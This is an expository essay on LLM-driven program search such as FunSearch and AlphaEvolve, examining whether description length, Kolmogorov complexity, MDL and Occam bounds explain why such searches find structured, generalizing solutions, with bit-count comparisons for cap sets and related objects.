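# Description length as the reason program search should yield structured solutions

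## Program search, description length and the claim that connects them

Program search methods solve a problem by searching among computer programs that produce solutions, rather than among the solutions themselves. Suppose a mathematician wants a large set of vectors with some special property. A conventional search changes a candidate set directly, swapping one vector for another and keeping the changes that help. A program search changes code that outputs a set, then runs the code and scores the output. This output is called the object, and it might be a set of vectors, a graph or a permutation. The evaluator is the fixed code that runs and scores each candidate program.

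Researchers in genetic programming have evolved programs in this way for decades. The approach drew wide attention in December 2023, when *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a large language model writes the new programs. The paper reported progress on an open problem in mathematics and offered a reason why searching among programs should work so well. A short program cannot store a large irregular object, so a search that favors short programs should also favor regular objects, which are often the good ones. This reasoning draws on a mathematical theory of description length that dates from the 1960s. FunSearch could work very well even if the reasoning is wrong or only partly right.

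### How FunSearch works

FunSearch's best-known results concern the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length *n*, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector when each entry is summed modulo 3. Geometrically, no three of them lie on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and Romera-Paredes (2024), in the conference keynote *FunSearch*, used the example of the cap set (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,2). No vector can be added to it, because each of the five remaining vectors completes a line with two that are already in the set. For instance, (2,1), (0,0) and (1,2) add up to (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of that search space at around 3<sup>1,600</sup>.

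In FunSearch, people write a fixed program skeleton, and the search changes only the part that makes the critical decision. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm that gives every vector a numerical priority, then goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a line. The search evolves the function that assigns the priorities. Any priority function that runs therefore yields a valid cap set, though possibly a small one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025), which presents a version of FunSearch for working mathematicians, calls this a "hard-soft" setting, in which the language model may be imprecise because rigorous code checks everything it proposes. The paper also notes that a priority function is only good or bad relative to a particular skeleton. The same function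 would give a different object if the skeleton removed elements from a full set instead of adding them to an empty one. The object's description therefore includes both the skeleton and the evolved function, and both count toward its length.

The search starts from a trivial function that gives every vector priority zero. The greedy algorithm then goes through the vectors in dictionary order and keeps exactly those that contain no 2. These vectors form a cap set of size 2<sup>*n*</sup>, or 256 in eight dimensions.

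From there the system runs in a loop. FunSearch picks two programs from a database of all the working programs found so far, sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and puts them into a prompt that ends with the header of version 2. The language model writes the body. The evaluator runs the result and discards it if it exceeds the time or memory limits or returns something invalid; otherwise it adds the program to the database with its score. The model (Codey, a relative of PaLM 2 trained on code) is not trained on the problem, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe it makes little use of the problem's context. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. The paper's results required on the order of a million samples.

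Without intervention, an evolving population of programs tends to fill with near-copies of one decent program. FunSearch therefore splits the population into islands that evolve separately. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a high-scoring program from a surviving island. Selection within an island favors high scores and, among programs with the same scores, shorter code.

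The same method also evolves decision rules. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be placed in a bin immediately, with the aim of using few bins. The evolved function scores the bins for each item, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score. Unlike a cap set in eight dimensions, which only has to be found once, a packing rule must also work on items that were not used in the search.

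FunSearch now has many successors, of which the best known is AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind. FunSearch evolves a single function of ten or twenty lines, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are similar open-source systems. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) adds a persistent agent that runs its own experiments before it submits a candidate for scoring. All of these systems keep FunSearch's outer loop, which scores programs and selects among them.

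### How long is a description?

The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to write it down in a code fixed in advance. The theory behind the FunSearch argument uses the most permissive code available, in which any program that prints the object and then halts counts as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is the length of the shortest such program:

$$K(x) = \min \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

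Here *U* is a fixed universal machine, in effect a programming language, and |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits.

A program that prints "ababab…" for a million characters needs only an instruction to print "ab" and the number of repetitions, 500,000, which fits into 19 bits. The shortest program for a million letters drawn at random almost certainly quotes the whole string, so the string's complexity is about equal to its length. Romera-Paredes makes the same contrast on a slide that shows sixteen characters of "abab" next to random keystrokes.

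The sixteen-character example is only an illustration, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains the theorem that limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, a string's complexity differs by at most a constant that is the same for every string, because a program in one language can run in the other with a fixed-length translator in front of it. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. A function of ten or twenty lines is short enough that the choice of language and libraries could matter a good deal.

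No algorithm can compute *K*. Finding the shortest program would require ruling out every shorter candidate, and *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) traces the obstacle to the halting problem, because some candidates run forever and no general method identifies which. *K* can still be approached from above, since any program that prints *x* proves that *K*(*x*) is at most that program's length, and a shorter program improves the bound. But Grünwald and Vitányi add that there is in general no way to tell whether the current bound is good. A short program found by search therefore gives only an upper bound on the object's complexity. A long program shows even less, since the search may have missed a much shorter one.

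A second and more serious difficulty for this argument is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A few lines of code can go through every subset of the 6,561 vectors in eight dimensions and print the first one that is a cap set of maximum size, which is the best possible solution. The optimal cap set therefore has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity whether or not it has any symmetry or pattern. The same is true of the optimum of any problem with finitely many candidates and an evaluator that fits in a few lines, so the claim that good solutions have low Kolmogorov complexity is nearly empty if read literally.

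The repair is to charge for time. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the links between learning and compression, give two standard ways of doing so. One fixes a time limit *t* in advance and asks for the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps. The other, due to Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

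$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t} \{\, |p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U(p) \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps} \,\}$$

Doubling the running time adds one bit, so running for a million steps adds about 20 bits. The exhaustive program has to go through 2<sup>6,561</sup> subsets, which adds at least 6,561 bits, so its description is no shorter than a list marking each vector yes or no. Under this measure, a structured solution is one with regularities that a short *and fast* rule can exploit, which is much closer to what people mean by structure.

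Levin's measure also has the advantage of being computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes, although this is of limited practical help. Goldberg and colleagues report that whether *Kt*(*x*) lies below a given threshold can be decided in exponential time, and nobody has yet proved that a fast method is impossible. They conclude that classical Kolmogorov complexity is "not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning". In program search, an evaluator that discards slow programs is in effect already using a time-bounded measure, even if the papers mention only Kolmogorov's.

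Often a program has to account for data and does not need to reproduce any one object exactly. The usual tool for that case is the minimum description length principle, or MDL. In its simplest form it tells the user to choose the hypothesis *H* that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to describe the data *D* with the hypothesis in hand. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with a curve through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to write down but leaves large errors, and recording the errors costs bits. With *n* points, a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through every one of them and leave no errors, but now the coefficients are expensive. A third-degree polynomial with small errors may beat both. If the hypothesis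 assigns probabilities to data, the second term is −log *P*(*D*|*H*), so data that the hypothesis makes likely are cheap to encode. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the first term as a complexity penalty: a hypothesis that takes more bits to state has to save correspondingly more on the data.

A memorized solution is a program with its answers written inside, so the second term is zero and the first is about as large as the data. Beyond that case, program search fits the formula less neatly than the shared vocabulary suggests. If a program prints a given object exactly, nothing is left to encode and the total is the program's length. If the search is for an object that nobody has seen, there is no *D*, only a score, and no rule fixes how many bits of extra code one more vector in a cap set is worth. Bin packing is closer to ordinary MDL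 because the search has training examples, but the evaluator still measures the number of bins used rather than description length.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at program-length complexity independently in the 1960s. Levin's version, which also counts running time, dates from 1984. Jorma Rissanen developed MDL as a practical statistical method from 1978 on.

### The claim as its proponents put it

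In the closing discussion of the FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that most problems people care about are structured, so they believe a program will describe the solutions more concisely than other representations would. They give the example of a few lines of code that generate a collection of 237,984 vectors, of a kind mathematicians use to build cap sets in high dimensions. FunSearch favors concise programs, so "in a loose sense" it searches for solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity. They believe this bias is key to the system's success on large instances.

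They also observe that FunSearch tended to produce symmetric solutions even though such solutions are rare. They attribute this to two causes: symmetric solutions take less information to specify, and language models, having learned from human code, tend to write code with human traits. The second cause is a rival to the first, because a model that imitates human programmers might well produce tidy, regular functions even in a system that did not take length into account.

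Google DeepMind's announcement dropped most of the hedging. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, state that the system favors "highly compact programs" of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this makes its output easier for researchers to understand. The 2024 keynote again presents the argument as a hypothesis that most problems of interest are structured, so their solutions have small Kolmogorov complexity, and that a search in program space implicitly looks for such solutions.

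Georgiev and colleagues give a slightly different and perhaps better version of the claim. Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. The best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short, elegant description as code, and many different natural programs generate it. An ordinary search can get stuck on countless "ugly" graphs that no small change improves, but these might not correspond to any simple program. Searching among programs "might act as a powerful prior for simplicity and structure" and so help the search avoid those graphs.

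This argument concerns how *many* programs produce an object, while Kolmogorov's definition uses only the shortest. In theory the two measures nearly coincide. Goldberg and colleagues note that a universal machine fed random bits outputs *x* with probability roughly 2<sup>−*K*(*x*)</sup>, so objects with short programs are also the ones random programs produce most often. But a language model does not write random bits. The objects it produces most often depend on what it has learned about code, which the theorem does not cover.

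Georgiev and colleagues also qualify the claim, saying that some optimal objects have no simple description even as a program, and that AlphaEvolve does well on those too. For most of their problems they used search mode, in which the evolved program is itself a search procedure that has a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. This considerably weakens the link to description length, because a program that starts from an earlier object does not describe the final object by itself, so its length no longer bounds the object's complexity.

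Most recently, the mathematician Geordie Williamson wrote in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) that a fundamental idea of the FunSearch paper is to look for objects that have concise descriptions as Python programs. He himself searched for large hypercubes inside a graph whose vertices are all the permutations of *n* things, and in a footnote he describes this as a search for "subgraphs of low Kolmogorov complexity". He adds that the space of programs is normally hard to search, and that language models help because they provide a working notion of when two programs are similar.

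### Four steps that can fail separately

These statements run together several ideas that need different kinds of evidence. Laid out in order, the argument goes:

1. Good solutions have short programs.
2. The search favors short programs.
3. Short programs that score well generalize.
4. People can understand what short programs produce.

"Short" has to mean "short and reasonably fast" throughout, or the exhaustive program makes the first line true of almost everything.

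Whether good solutions have short programs depends on the problem, not on the search method. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that good solutions do have short programs for most problems people care about. When they don't, a preference for short programs steers the search away from the irregular solution that would have scored best.

Even if a short program exists, the search may not favor it or find it. In an example from Ellenberg and colleagues, FunSearch frequently succeeds in the first generation when asked for a program that recognizes prime numbers. It has much more trouble with numbers that are five less than a prime, although the second program is just the first with 5 added to the input. The two tasks have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, so that alone cannot explain how easily a language model reaches a program. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) analyzes a more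 general obstacle. Many search methods learn about a program only through its score, and their difficulty depends on how many parts of the program have to change together before the score changes.

Generalization means good performance on inputs or sizes that played no part in the search. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), which applies program search to predicting how people and other agents behave, makes the strongest version of the claim. Citing Solomonoff's theory, it calls the search for minimal programs "theoretically optimal for generalization". But a short program can fit a few cases by luck, as cap sets show. The starting function, which gives every vector the same priority, is about as short as a function can be. In one and two dimensions it produces cap sets of sizes 2 and 4, which are the best possible, so no program could have beaten it in a search scored only on those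 dimensions. In three dimensions it gives 8 where the maximum is 9, in six it gives 64 where the maximum is 112, and in eight it gives 256, half the size of FunSearch's best. Any guarantee of generalization therefore has to depend on how short the program is relative to the number of cases it was scored on.

The last step concerns whether readers can understand the result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) restates the common view that a result found in function space is easier to understand than the bare result, because it comes with a description of how to produce it. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on FunSearch, said of its solutions in 2023, "When I study them, I learn something." *Bruhat Intervals That Are Large Hypercubes* (2026), which he wrote with Libedinsky, Williamson and others, reports that AlphaEvolve's program for hypercubes was highly interpretable and that they could explain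 within a few days why it worked. It also reports that nobody has yet found a satisfying explanation for why FunSearch's eight-dimensional cap set is so large, and that there may not be one.

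## When a program is shorter than a list of its output

A short program cannot store a large irregular object, which can be proved by counting. There are 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 binary strings shorter than *m* bits, and a program prints at most one object before it halts. So fewer than 2<sup>*n*−*c*</sup> of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of length *n* have a program shorter than *n* − *c* bits, a fraction of less than one in 2<sup>*c*</sup>. For example, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. A program that quotes the string needs only on the order of log *n* extra bits to mark where the quotation ends, so most strings have a complexity close to their length.

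Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the counting argument holds for every code in which each description identifies a single object. Changing the language changes which objects have short descriptions, but only a small fraction of objects can have them in any language.

If a program is much shorter than its output, the output belongs to a tiny minority of objects. The theorem doesn't involve scores, so it doesn't show whether that minority includes good cap sets. It also applies only when the program is in fact much shorter. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare "more than 200,000 vectors" with "a few lines of code", which are different units. When both are converted to bits, the results are less uniform.

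### Some objects measured in bits

Take the cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. Marking each of the 6,561 vectors yes or no costs 6,561 bits, but only 8% of the answers are yes, and a better code exploits that. It numbers all the ways of choosing 512 vectors out of 6,561 and stores one number, which takes

$$\log_2 \binom{6561}{512} \approx 2{,}587 \text{ bits}$$

or about 323 bytes. Most of those choices are not even cap sets, so a code that made use of the no-line rule would need fewer bits still.

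*Wiskundige ontdekkingen door Large Language Models* (Gijswijt, 2024), an article in a Dutch mathematics journal, includes the priority function that generates this set. The function has about 680 characters including indentation, or about 5,400 bits at eight bits per character, which makes it twice as long as the list. Eight bits per character may be unfair to the function. If the list is also written in Python, as a hexadecimal number of 647 characters, the two are about equal in length. The function needs further code to run the greedy algorithm, which adds about 690 characters without comments, and the number needs code to unpack it.

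Smaller cap sets are worse. Gijswijt gives a formula that produces a largest possible cap set in four dimensions, with 20 vectors:

`(1+el[0]+el[1]+(el[2]==2)+(el[3]==2))%2`

The 39-character program is longer than a direct encoding of its output, because specifying a choice of 20 vectors out of 81 takes only 62 bits, less than eight characters take up.

The program becomes shorter than the list once the object is large enough, and one of FunSearch's functions shows where this happens. The function builds collections of strings of *n* numbers from 0 to 8, arranged in a ring so that 8 is next to 0. Two strings clash if their numbers are equal or adjacent at every position, and the aim is to find a large collection in which no two strings clash. This models messages sent over a channel that can confuse neighboring symbols. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report a single function that matches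 the best known sizes for every *n* from 3 to 7. It is about 190 characters long, or 1,500 bits.

| *n* | Possible strings | Strings in the collection | Bits to list the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 81 | 362 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 324 | 1,856 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 1,458 | 9,856 |
| 6 | 531,441 | 6,561 | 51,000 |
| 7 | 4,782,969 | 26,244 | 235,000 |

The function is four times as long as the list at *n* = 3, slightly shorter at *n* = 4 and about 150 times shorter at *n* = 7. With the skeleton included, the program takes about 7,900 bits and is first shorter than the list at *n* = 5. But the same function works for all five sizes, so the fair comparison is with the five lists together, which take about 298,000 bits.

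The collection behind the phrase "a few lines of code" is larger again. It has 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, of which exactly 17 are nonzero, and no two vectors have their nonzero entries in the same places. A list has to pick 237,984 of the 346,104 possible sets of places, which takes about 310,000 bits. It then has to record whether each nonzero entry is a 1 or a 2, which takes 17 bits per vector, or about 4.05 million bits. The total is 4.36 million. The published function has about 600 characters, or 4,800 bits, which is 900 times less. (Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed unused lines before publishing their functions, so the text that came out of the search may have been longer.)

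A program may also need to produce many small objects instead of one large one. In the search for hypercubes among permutations, Ellenberg and colleagues scored each AlphaEvolve program on every *n* from 10 to 50, and each *n* calls for a pair of permutations of *n* things. Storing one permutation takes 22 bits for *n* = 10 and 214 bits for *n* = 50. Storing one for every size takes 4,559 bits, so storing the pairs takes 9,118 bits, or about 1,140 characters. No Python function could be as short as the 44 bits for the single pair at *n* = 10, but a function that covers all 41 sizes could be shorter than the full list.

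The evolved program is nevertheless "rather long", and much of its code does nothing, so its text may well exceed 1,140 characters. Ellenberg and colleagues extracted a rule from it that is short, at least when *n* is a power of two. The first permutation comes from writing each position in binary and reversing the digits, and the second is the first read backwards. Only two of the scored sizes, 16 and 32, are powers of two, and storing the pairs of permutations for both would take just 324 bits. At *n* = 1,024, a single pair takes about 17,500 bits, while the rule stays the same length.

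The counting argument is therefore stronger when the object is larger and when the evaluator scores more sizes, because a list of the output grows with both while a rule hardly changes in length. For a single object of a few thousand bits, a program can contain the entire answer and still look short.

### What belongs in the count

Lines of code are a poor measure of length because a single line can hold a lot of data. The 512-vector cap set would fit on one line as a 779-digit integer, so stored constants have to count in full. FunSearch's best heuristic for one family of bin-packing benchmarks is mostly a table of ten thresholds for the gap an item would leave and eleven corresponding scores.

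However, constants that look like memorization can contain very little information. After studying the 512-vector cap set, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote an explicit construction that stores 24 groups of four coordinates and eight groups of three. The lists take up much of the code, but choosing 24 groups out of 70 and eight out of 56 takes only 92 bits. The remaining conditions mostly concern "reflections", pairs of coordinates in mirrored positions that hold the same value. This set probably has a description well below 2,587 bits in some reasonable code, although neither published program is that short.

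The skeleton counts too. The four-dimensional formula above takes only the values 0 and 1, so all it does is split the 81 vectors into two groups. The greedy skeleton does everything else. The appropriate quantity for this situation is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it receives some other information *s* for free:

$$K(x \mid s) = \min \{\, |p| : U(s, p) = x \,\}$$

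Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a long random number and the same number multiplied by three. Either number is complex by itself but simple given the other. In program search, *s* is the skeleton and the libraries it imports. All the candidates in a run share *s*, so leaving it out doesn't affect comparisons between them. It makes a large difference to claims about the object *x* itself, whose complexity can be as high as *K*(*s*) + *K*(*x*|*s*), up to a constant. In the extreme case, the skeleton contains the answer, so an empty function appears to compress it perfectly.

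The 24-dimensional collection is a milder case of the same thing. An earlier FunSearch program led the researchers to notice a symmetry, which they built into the new skeleton. The skeleton divides the 24 coordinates into eight groups of three, and whenever it adds a vector, it also adds every version produced by rotating the entries within groups. The search then only has to choose one vector from each such family. No two chosen vectors can have the same number of nonzero entries in every group, so there can be at most 2,472 of them. Recording which vectors were chosen takes at most about 20,600 bits.

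The symmetry therefore reduces the problem from 4.36 million bits to 20,600, a factor of more than 200, before the search evaluates any programs. The evolved function reduces it by another factor of about four, but that gain disappears if the skeleton is counted, since the skeleton and function together come to about 28,000 bits. A stored list of the chosen vectors, with code to expand it, would be about as long. Either version is some 150 times shorter than the full list of vectors, so the collection is compressible, but nearly all of the compression comes from the symmetry, which people wrote into the skeleton, and very little from the few lines that the search evolved.

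### The invariance theorem and its constant

All of these program lengths are lengths in Python. The invariance theorem limits how much that can matter. In symbols, for any two universal languages, with complexities *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub>, there is a constant *C* such that for every string *x*

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

Here *C* is the length of a compiler that translates programs from one language into the other, using the direction that needs the longer compiler.

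A compiler for a full programming language can easily take tens of thousands of characters, or hundreds of thousands of bits. That is much less than 4.36 million bits but far more than 2,587 or 9,118. The difference between two languages may be much less than *C*, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that the theory is therefore "inherently asymptotic" and that it is not very meaningful to say that a particular object has a complexity of so many bits.

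Even small features of a language can matter when programs are this short. In Python, `el[-1]` is the last entry of a vector, so an index that runs off the front wraps around to the back. The FunSearch program that revealed the symmetry uses this to look up the entries four and eight places back from the current one while always staying within the same group of coordinates. In a language without wraparound, the program would need slightly more code to express the symmetry, which the researchers later built into their skeleton.

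### Libraries and language models as codes

Programmers can extend a language to make their programs shorter. If the same expression occurs in many programs, giving it a name shortens all of them. Research on library learning automates this step. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, set out the standard criterion, used by the program-learning system DreamCoder (2023) among others. It scores a set *H* of helper functions by its compression utility,

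$$\mathrm{CU}(H) = \sum_{h \in H} |h| \cdot \mathrm{occ}(h)$$

where |*h*| is the number of basic operations in a helper and occ(*h*) is the number of solved programs that contain it, leaving out cases where it is only part of another helper. A helper with 10 operations that occurs in six programs scores 60. A strict count of description length would give less, because the definition still takes up 10 operations and each call takes one, for a net saving of 44. Even finding the best single helper is NP-complete in a simplified version of the problem, so nobody expects a fast exact method.

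DreamCoder chooses helpers that compress the tasks it has already solved. Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested whether people do the same. Sixty people built patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern for later use. In one of the two experiments, each group of four targets shared a hidden part, so it helped to anticipate later targets. The helpers that people saved were consistent with compressing future tasks. Neither compression of past tasks nor a language model writing Python could account for them. Which library is good, and therefore which programs are short, depends on the problems its author expects to meet.

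It also matters when a helper entered the library. NumPy, the numerical library that FunSearch's skeletons import, existed long before FunSearch and serves many other programs, so it makes no sense to count its full length as part of one cap set's description. Someone who writes a helper after seeing the solution only moves bits from the program into the library. The notion of reflections falls in between. Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced it after studying the 512-vector cap set, but a close variant also helps to describe the best cap set in six dimensions, so its length can be split between at least two objects.

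A language model can serve as the code. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses one to recover a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The model assigns a probability to each successive token, a word or piece of a word, and multiplying these gives the probability *p* of the whole program. Its length is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a program with probability 1/1,024 is 10 bits long. The counting argument still holds because probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> programs can have a length of *m* bits or less.

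In this system, the program's length also limits how many queries the algorithm needs, where each query is an input for which the user supplies the correct output. If the target program has a length of 60 bits and every answer provides at least two bits of information, the algorithm stops after at most 30 queries. Because many different program texts compute the same function, Chan and Cotterell add up the probabilities of all the programs that agree on a sample of inputs. The length therefore depends on what a program does rather than how it is written. Their method beat an agent that used the language model alone by up to 22 percentage points, although badly calibrated probabilities limited its accuracy.

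In such a code, the priority function for the 512-vector cap set is probably shorter than the list. It needs to average less than 3.8 bits per character, which should be easy for a model trained on Python, especially as the function makes the comparison `el[1] == el[-1]` three times. But this length is conditional on the model, which is very large. StarCoder, an open model that Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried in FunSearch, has 15 billion parameters. The length is also conditional on the prompt. FunSearch's prompts contain two earlier programs, and a near-copy of either is likely to be very short in this code even if its text is long.

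### Does the language decide what is simple?

If program length depends this much on languages and libraries, perhaps "simple" only means "short in the language I chose". For example, adding a one-character instruction to Python that prints the 512-vector cap set would give the set a one-character program.

Grünwald and Vitányi regard complexity as an objective attribute of the object because, by the invariance theorem, it differs by at most a constant between universal languages. This argument works for the 24-dimensional collection, which remains hugely compressible even after adding the length of a compiler. It doesn't work for a cap set of 2,587 bits, because one new instruction in the language is enough to change whether the program is shorter than the list.

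The counting argument is a better answer for small objects. The new instruction makes only one object simple, and anyone who adds it has to know that object already. If people choose a language before they know the solution, a program much shorter than the list is strong evidence that the solution is special *relative to that language*. Python meets this condition for cap sets. A language model may not, because one trained after December 2023 could have had the published priority function in its training data and might give it a short code for that reason alone.

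The objection still rules out some claims about structure. A solution that is short in Python with NumPy has the kinds of regularity that programmers and mathematicians have found worth naming, such as remainders, sums and symmetries, and another language would favor other kinds. This may not matter much for program search, which only needs good solutions to be short in the language it uses, but that has to be checked separately for each problem.

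## Why a short program that fits the data should hold on unseen cases

There are few short programs, which limits how often one of them can fit the data by luck. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) turned this into a theorem about learning. The theorem is the main mathematical support for the third step of the argument, that short programs that score well generalize, but program search often doesn't meet its conditions.

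### The Occam bound

Suppose a program has to answer a yes-or-no question about each input, such as whether a number is prime. Someone draws *m* inputs independently at random and supplies the right answers. The program's error rate is the probability that it gets a new input from the same source wrong. A program with error rate ε answers all *m* examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. For example, a program with a 10% error rate has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of answering 100 examples correctly.

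A bad program picked in advance would almost never fit the data. But a search tries many programs and keeps whichever fits, and among enough bad programs, one will fit by chance. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the programs' individual probabilities. There are infinitely many programs, so the sum stays small only if the theorem's guarantee is weaker for long programs than for short ones.

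To do this, write the programs in a code where no program is the beginning of another. If coin tosses decide the bits, the chance of spelling out a program *p* is 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>. The tosses can spell out only one program, so these chances add up to at most 1. Now give each program its own threshold ε<sub>*p*</sub>, chosen so that e<sup>−ε<sub>*p*</sub>*m*</sup> equals δ2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, where δ is the risk of failure one is willing to accept. The probability that any program with an error rate above its threshold fits all the examples is then at most

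$$\sum_p e^{-\varepsilon_p m} = \delta \sum_p 2^{-|p|} \le \delta$$

Solving for the threshold gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that fits all *m* examples satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{|p| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

A 400-bit program is about 50 characters of plain text. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is 277 + 3 = 280, where the 277 comes from the program's length and the 3 from δ. If the program fits 1,000 examples, its error rate is therefore at most 0.28, and if it fits 10,000, at most 0.028. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only 4 to the numerator.

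A lookup table that stores *m* one-bit labels takes at least *m* bits, so the formula gives an error bound of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, however many examples there are. Tossing a coin has an error rate of only one half, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a lookup table on new inputs. A program has to be shorter than about 0.72*m* bits for the bound to fall below one half.

The bound covers every program at once, so it holds however the search found its program and however many others it tried first. The program doesn't have to be the shortest one, which was the main point of the 1987 paper. Finding the shortest rule that fits is NP-hard for some kinds of rules, so Blumer and colleagues asked what a nearly shortest rule would achieve. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) restates the 1987 definition, in which an Occam algorithm runs in polynomial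 time and returns a rule of at most ℓ<sup>*c*</sup>*m*<sup>α</sup> bits, where ℓ is the length of the true rule, *m* is the number of examples, *c* is at least 1 and α is less than 1. The rule's length then grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the bound goes to zero. For example, if the true rule takes 100 bits and the algorithm returns rules of up to 100√*m* bits, the rule it returns after a million examples could be 100,000 bits long and still have an error rate of at most about 7%.

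### MDL and Solomonoff's weighting

Minimum description length also favors a short program over a table of labels, even if the program makes a few mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program gets 20 of 1,000 labels wrong. Recording which 20 are wrong takes about 138 bits, and recording the number of mistakes takes about 10. The total is about 248 bits, which is shorter than a 400-bit program that makes no mistakes.

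The Occam bound as derived above only covers programs that fit perfectly. A standard version for the others adds a margin to the observed error rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{|p| \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 400 bits and 10,000 examples the margin is 0.12, so tolerating mistakes makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction combines the predictions of every program that reproduces the data so far, weighting each program *p* by 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, where |*p*| is its length in bits. Suppose a 60-bit program produces the first 100 bits of a sequence. Programs that contain those 100 bits verbatim can continue the sequence in any way, but their weights add up to at most 2<sup>−100</sup>, because each needs 100 bits just to store the data. The 60-bit program therefore has at least 2<sup>40</sup> times their combined weight, or about a trillion times.

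If one of the programs generates the sequence, the vote can be wrong only a limited number of times. Each time it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have predicted wrongly, and they are dropped. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true program, so the vote makes at most |*p*| mistakes. For a sequence with a 400-bit program, that means at most 400 wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

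These approaches make different assumptions about where the data come from. The Occam bound requires independent examples from a single source, which can be any source, and new cases from that same source. Solomonoff's vote works without independence, but it requires the sequence to come from a program or, in the full theory, from a probability distribution that a program can compute. It limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. MDL compares ways of writing down the data already in hand, which requires no assumption about their source, though drawing a conclusion about new data still does.

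Solomonoff's vote is also uncomputable. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite the philosopher Sven Neth's objection that predictions have to come from computable approximations of the theory, while the usual reply to the complaint that program length depends on the language works only for the uncomputable ideal.

### Finding the short program

The Occam bound only helps someone who has already found a short program that fits. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, studied whether a language model can do the finding. (ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the examples.) For programs of *L* symbols from an alphabet Σ, they state the bound as

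$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{L \ln|\Sigma| + \ln(2L^2/\delta)}{m}$$

This argument applies to a search that tries all programs from shortest to longest and stops at the first that fits. This search needs few examples but takes far too long. Even with an alphabet of 10 symbols, there are 10<sup>20</sup> programs of length 20.

The usual alternative is to train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps to reduce its error. This is much faster but can need far more examples. In one of the tasks, the label depends on whether the number of ones at ten secret positions in a string of 100 bits is odd or even. There are 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ways to choose the positions, so naming them takes only 44 bits. Any wrong choice matches the label of each random example with probability one half, so 100 examples are almost certain to rule out all the wrong choices. But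 a choice with nine correct positions does no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no information about which adjustments would help. Singhal and colleagues prove that a standard form of it needs at least on the order of √*N*/2<sup>*b*</sup> examples, where *N* is the number of possible choices, making √*N* about 4 million here, and *b* is the number of bits of precision in each gradient value.

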